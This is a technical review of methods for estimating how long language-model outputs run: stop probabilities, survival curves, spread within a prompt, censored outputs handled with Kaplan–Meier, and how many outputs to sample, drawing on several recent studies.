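A small mismatch between the estimates and the sampled lengths may arise when one machine samples the outputs and another recomputes their probabilities later, because differences in batch size or low-level software can change the results slightly. Shi and colleagues used a similar split for a related purpose. One group of machines exported the model's hidden states and another generated the outputs, without strict control of these conditions. They believe the effect is small compared with the randomness of sampling, but they did not measure it. Small errors in stop probabilities can add up, since reading 0.002 instead of 0.001 at each of 500 steps raises the sum by 0.5. Recording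 the probabilities during sampling avoids the problem.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so it helps to repeat the check on parts of the outputs. For any group of steps, the stop probabilities must add up, within sampling error, to the number of outputs that stopped at those steps. The group might be the first 100 steps, all steps after a full stop, or all steps with a stop probability between 0.1 and 0.2, as long as the text so far determines whether a step belongs to it. Choosing steps by what happened afterwards, such as the last ten steps of each output, would break the equality.

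The same reasoning applies to other quantities that a model provides at every step. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) add up the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, at each step of an output. They prove that the average of this sum over outputs equals the entropy of the whole output, including its length. They estimated it by sampling 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The estimate is too low if any outputs reach the limit, because it omits their later steps. The missing amount is at most the average number of tokens beyond the limit times the logarithm of the number of possible tokens.

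### Comparing the survival curves

The sum-to-one check tests whether the probabilities belong to the outputs, but not whether the estimator combines them correctly. Someone could pass the check and still make the mistake of putting a single output's stop probabilities into the survival formula. Comparing the whole estimated survival curve with the sampled one catches such mistakes.

1. Estimate the survival function from one set of outputs, or from stop-suppressed paths.
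2. Sample a fresh set of N outputs with the same settings, and find the share S still running at each step.
3. Compare the gap at each step with its standard error, √(S(1 − S)/N + e²), where e is the standard error of the estimate.

The second set of outputs should be sampled separately from the first, because two curves computed from the same outputs share their errors. If both curves came from the first set and it happened to contain too many long outputs, both would be too high and could still agree.

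With 200 fresh outputs and an estimate with no error of its own, the standard error at S = 0.5 is 0.035, so a gap of up to 7 percentage points is unremarkable. Over hundreds of steps, a few larger gaps will appear by chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accounts for this by using only the largest gap on the curve. For 200 outputs and a correct curve, that gap exceeds about 9.6 percentage points only 5% of the time, so the comparison can miss an error of several percentage points.

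Comparing the estimates with sampled lengths is an even weaker check for very long outputs. If none of N sampled outputs exceeds a certain length, the true share that would exceed it could still be as high as about 3/N, or 1.5% for 200 outputs.

### Lengths for a single prompt

Shi and colleagues sampled 200 outputs from Qwen3-32B for each of 300 prompts, with the model's thinking mode off and its recommended settings (a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95). For the median prompt, the standard deviation of the output lengths was 14.5% of their mean.

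Whether the lengths pass as normally distributed (following a bell curve) depends on how strict the test is. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which is sensitive to small deviations, rejected normality for 219 of the 298 prompts whose outputs varied in length, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected it for only 72. The deviations were mostly small. The average distance from the mean is 0.798 standard deviations in a normal distribution, and the median of this average across the prompts was 0.783. The share of outputs within a given distance of the mean was also within about 2 percentage points of the normal value at all four distances tested.

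A normal distribution therefore describes the middle of these distributions well, but it can fit the tail badly. For one prompt, a runaway output raised the standard deviation of the lengths to 61% of their mean. A normal distribution fitted to that prompt's other outputs would give such a length almost no probability.

The spread also grew with the mean length. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship for each of six models. The next table gives the standard deviation on each model's line at that model's average length.

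| Model | Mean tokens | Standard deviation | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1,443 | 185 | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1,480 | 261 | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 908 | 162 | 18% |
| Llama3-8B | 555 | 112 | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 814 | 171 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled, thinking on | 676 | 226 | 33% |

For Qwen3-32B, open-ended questions tended to have more spread than the line predicts, and tightly specified instructions, such as rewriting code with given variable names, had less. Spread also differs between models, so a value measured on one model is not a safe default for another.

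### The segment model

Shi and colleagues explain the bell curve by dividing an output into segments, such as sentences, list items or steps of reasoning. The model finishes a segment and then either continues with another or stops. Let M be the number of segments, with mean n, and let the segments have a mean length of m tokens and a variance of v. If M is unrelated to the lengths of the segments, then

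mean length = m × n,

variance of length = n × v + m² × (variance of M).

Suppose an answer has 45 sentences on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and a sentence has 20 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The mean length is 900 tokens. The variance is 45 × 100 + 400 × 36 = 18,900, so the standard deviation is about 137 tokens, or 15% of the mean. About a quarter of the variance comes from the lengths of the sentences, and the rest comes from the number of sentences.

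If the answer instead has the same 1 in 45 chance of ending after every sentence, the mean is still 900 tokens, but the standard deviation of the number of sentences rises from 6 to 44.5. The standard deviation of the length rises to about 892 tokens, or 99% of the mean. So the measurements rule out a constant chance of stopping per segment as well as a constant hazard per token. A spread of 15% requires the number of segments to cluster around a typical value, so the chance of stopping has to rise as the answer nears its usual length.

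If an output had to pass through k independent stages, each with a constant chance of ending, the standard deviation of its length would be about 1/√k of the mean. A spread of 14.5% corresponds to about 47 stages, and a constant hazard corresponds to one.

Shi and colleagues prove that the length is close to normal if the number of segments is, but they only assume that the number of segments is close to normal, so their model explains less than it may appear to. They tested consequences of the model, such as the relationship between mean and spread, but not the segments themselves. The model also assumes that the number of segments is unrelated to their length, which could be false if, for example, a language model writes either a few long paragraphs or many short ones.

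Their hazards come from observed lengths, not from token probabilities. In the first section's example, lengths are grouped into bins of about 97 tokens, and the hazard is the share of outputs reaching a bin that end in it. This share climbs from about 0 to about 1. In a finite sample, it is always 1 in the last bin because the longest output ends there, so only the earlier bins provide evidence that the hazard rises. The curve shows how the lengths are distributed but does not test whether stop probabilities would have predicted that distribution.

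### Why other studies find wider spreads

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* reports an average spread of 109% of the mean, far above the spread for any of the six models in the table. Neither the model nor the type of task explains the difference. The study used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Shi and colleagues found a spread of about 20% for Llama3-8B. In the scheduling study, the average spread was 87% even for code and other structured output, and it reached 135% for conversation and roleplay.

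The prompt collection is also an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues tested two models, including Llama-3-8B, on four types of task, including chat prompts from the same collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.8. For every combination of model and task, the typical output differed from the prompt's median length by between 11.5% and 18.2%. If the lengths follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 14% to 23%.

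One remaining difference is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Wang and colleagues used a fixed one throughout. In their separate test of Qwen2.5-7B on 500 programming problems, adding it usually shortened the outputs and often reduced their variance. Temperature, chat formatting and the selection of prompts could matter too. Recorded stop probabilities would help explain the long outputs by showing whether the model passed several points where stopping was likely or never reached one.

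Wang and colleagues also found long tails for some prompts, so a small typical deviation does not rule out outputs much longer than the median. They sampled 100 outputs for each of a few selected prompts, and in six examples the longest output was between 2 and 4 times the median. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the median, the longest of 100 outputs would typically be about 1.4 times the median.

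The scheduling study's log-t distribution has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, so the study calculates the mean only after applying the token limit. That mean keeps growing as the limit rises, whereas the mean of a normal distribution would hardly change if the limit were already far above most output lengths. A test of fit on 100 outputs per prompt cannot reliably distinguish between distributions that differ mainly in the far tail, since few or none of the outputs fall there. The test is also more lenient than it appears, because the study fitted each distribution to the same outputs it used for the test.

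### Lengths pooled over many prompts

Many published length distributions combine outputs to different prompts, so they are a poor guide to how much length varies for a single prompt. Suppose that half of all prompts have a mean output length of 100 tokens and the other half 1,000, and that the standard deviation for each prompt is 15% of its mean. The pooled mean is 550 tokens. The pooled variance is the average variance within prompts, 11,362, plus the variance between their means, 202,500. The pooled standard deviation is therefore about 462 tokens, or 84% of the pooled mean, compared with 15% for each prompt.

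In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) counted the words in 14,301 answers by GPT-4o to questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. At a temperature of 0.7, 95% of answers to plainly worded questions had at most about 109 words, but the longest had 680.

Most of this spread at a temperature of 0.7 probably comes from differences between questions. At temperature 0, sampling adds little or no randomness, so differences in length come almost entirely from the questions, and raising the temperature to 0.7 barely changed the distribution. When the researchers fitted a three-parameter curve to the lengths at each temperature, the location was 25.6 words at 0 and 26.2 at 0.7, the scale was 13.6 and 14.2, and the shape was the same.

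More than 5% of the answers in this group were longer than 100 words, so their lengths cannot have the upper bound of 60.8 words that Jiao and colleagues infer from the shape parameter, −0.41. The error probably comes from a sign convention. They fitted the curve with SciPy, a software library in which a negative shape parameter means a heavy tail without an upper bound, while many textbooks use the opposite sign. Under SciPy's convention, the fitted curve's 95th percentile is 108.8 words, very close to the observed 108.7. The data therefore show a long tail over many questions.

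Cheng and colleagues report that output lengths in their experiments typically show exponential decay, as a constant hazard would produce. But they, too, combined 100 prompts for each task, and a mixture of prompts can produce this curve even if the hazard for each prompt rises steeply.

### Outputs that reach a limit

Sampled lengths need special treatment when outputs are censored, meaning cut off before the model finishes. *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window* (Nagpal, 2025) considers a model whose prompt and output must fit into a shared window of 512 tokens. With a 400-token prompt, the output has to stop after 112 tokens, even if it is unfinished.

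Leaving out unfinished outputs removes mostly long ones, so outputs look shorter than they are. Counting unfinished outputs as if they had ended at the cutoff has the same effect, because their true lengths are greater.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, counts an unfinished output up to the length at which it was cut off and then drops it. If n outputs are still under observation at a given length and d of them end there, the estimated hazard is d/n. As before, the survival function is the product of the factors (1 − d/n). In Nagpal's example, three of eight outputs finish, and the estimated chance of ending within 256 tokens is 0.453. The following sequence of events is consistent with that estimate.

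| Event | Outputs under observation | Estimated share still running |
|---|---|---|
| An output ends | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| An output reaches its limit | 7 | 0.875 |
| An output ends | 6 | 0.875 × 5/6 = 0.729 |
| An output reaches its limit | 5 | 0.729 |
| An output ends | 4 | 0.729 × 3/4 = 0.547 |

The chance of ending within 256 tokens is 1 − 0.547 = 0.453, or 45.3%. Leaving out the five unfinished outputs would give 3/3, or 100%. Counting them as finished at their limits would give 7/8, or 87.5%, because four of the five reached their limit within 256 tokens.

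Nagpal also ran a simulation on recorded chatbot conversations, treating the last reply in each conversation as the output and everything before it as the prompt. Because the full replies were available, Nagpal could compare each method's estimate with the true share of replies within 256 tokens, which was 0.491 in both parts of the data.

| Method | Estimate, training part | Estimate, test part |
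|---|---|---|
| Leave out unfinished replies | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Count unfinished replies as finished | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |

Kaplan–Meier was the most accurate in both parts, with errors of about 0.01 and 0.02. Its estimates were slightly too low, which made replies look a little longer than they were.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the point where an output gets cut off is unrelated to how long it would have been. Suppose half of all requests have short prompts and 100-token answers, while the other half have long prompts that leave room for only 50 tokens of a 300-token answer. The long answers leave the calculation at 50 tokens, and every remaining output ends at 100. The method would then estimate that no output runs past 100 tokens, although half would reach 300 if they weren't cut off.

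In Nagpal's simulation, a reply's limit depended on the length of the conversation before it, so a relationship between conversation length and reply length could account for some of the remaining error. Jiao and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between question length and answer length in their data (a correlation of −0.08), but this may not hold for other tasks. The assumption that cutoffs are unrelated to how long an output would have been is also doubtful when users stop answers that seem too long, or when a program cuts off outputs that have begun to loop.

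For a single prompt with a fixed token limit, every cutoff happens at the same length, so Kaplan–Meier gives the same result as calculating the fraction of outputs still running at each step. It cannot estimate anything beyond the limit, and the area under its curve is the mean of the capped lengths.

Someone who has recorded stop probabilities can replace d/n with the average stop probability of the outputs still under observation. This estimator handles unfinished outputs the same way and depends on the same assumption.

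### How many outputs to sample

The number of outputs needed depends on the quantity of interest. The next table gives approximate numbers for one prompt, at 95% confidence.

| Quantity | Desired accuracy | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, if the spread is 15% of the mean | within 2% | 216 |
| Mean length, if the spread is 109% of the mean | within 2% | 11,400 |
| Standard deviation, if lengths follow a bell curve | within 10% | 193 |
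| Chance of ending by a given step, if near 50% | within 5 percentage points | 385 |
| Average sum of stop probabilities | within 0.1 | at most 385 |

Shi and colleagues chose 200 outputs per prompt because they calculated that about 193 are needed to estimate the standard deviation of length to within 10% with 95% confidence. If lengths follow a bell curve, the standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(2(K − 1)) of the true standard deviation, where K is the number of outputs. Setting 1.96 times this to 0.1 gives K = 193. With tails as heavy as those of their median prompt, the number needed rises to about 226. Rare runaway outputs can make it far larger, and if the variance is infinite, no number is enough.

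Estimating the centre of a length distribution takes fewer sampled outputs than estimating its spread. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* reports that the centre parameter was already accurate with few outputs per prompt, while the spread parameter kept improving as the number grew. The study used 20 outputs per prompt to balance accuracy against the computation needed to generate more outputs.

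When estimating the average length over many prompts, sampling more prompts usually reduces the error more than sampling more outputs per prompt. In the example with means of 100 and 1,000 tokens, sampling one output for each of 100 randomly chosen prompts estimates the pooled mean with a standard error of 46 tokens. Sampling 100 outputs for each of the same prompts takes 100 times as much compute and lowers the standard error only to 45 tokens, because nearly all the error comes from which prompts were chosen.

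### The missing direct comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a length distribution calculated from a left-to-right model's stop probabilities with the lengths of its sampled outputs or lists. Ansari's check on 5,000 replies compared the probability of a complete valid answer, not a distribution of lengths. Boyd and colleagues estimated when GPT-2's sentences would end, but they tested the variance of the estimators. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* comes closest by comparing a diffusion model's expected lengths with its final lengths, but it does not test the predicted spread.

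The experiment would be straightforward to run with an open-weight model. It could use 30 prompts, including short questions and requests for essays, bulleted lists and JSON lists.

1. Sample 200 outputs per prompt, and record the stop probability at every step after applying the decoding settings.
2. Check that the stop probabilities along these outputs add up to 1 on average, or to the share of finished outputs.
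3. Estimate the survival function from the recorded probabilities, and again from stop-suppressed paths with the same total number of tokens.
4. Sample another 200 outputs per prompt, and compare their lengths with both estimates.
5. For the lists, repeat the comparison with items in place of tokens.

If the ordinary outputs average about 900 tokens each, the two sets would contain about 11 million tokens in total. The stop-suppressed paths would add about half that many.

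If the estimates matched the sampled lengths within sampling error, that would confirm only that the programs are correct, because the mathematics guarantees that correct programs agree. The more informative results would be how many tokens each method needs for the same accuracy, how often stop-suppressed sampling misses a rare loop, and how far off the estimate from a single greedy output is.
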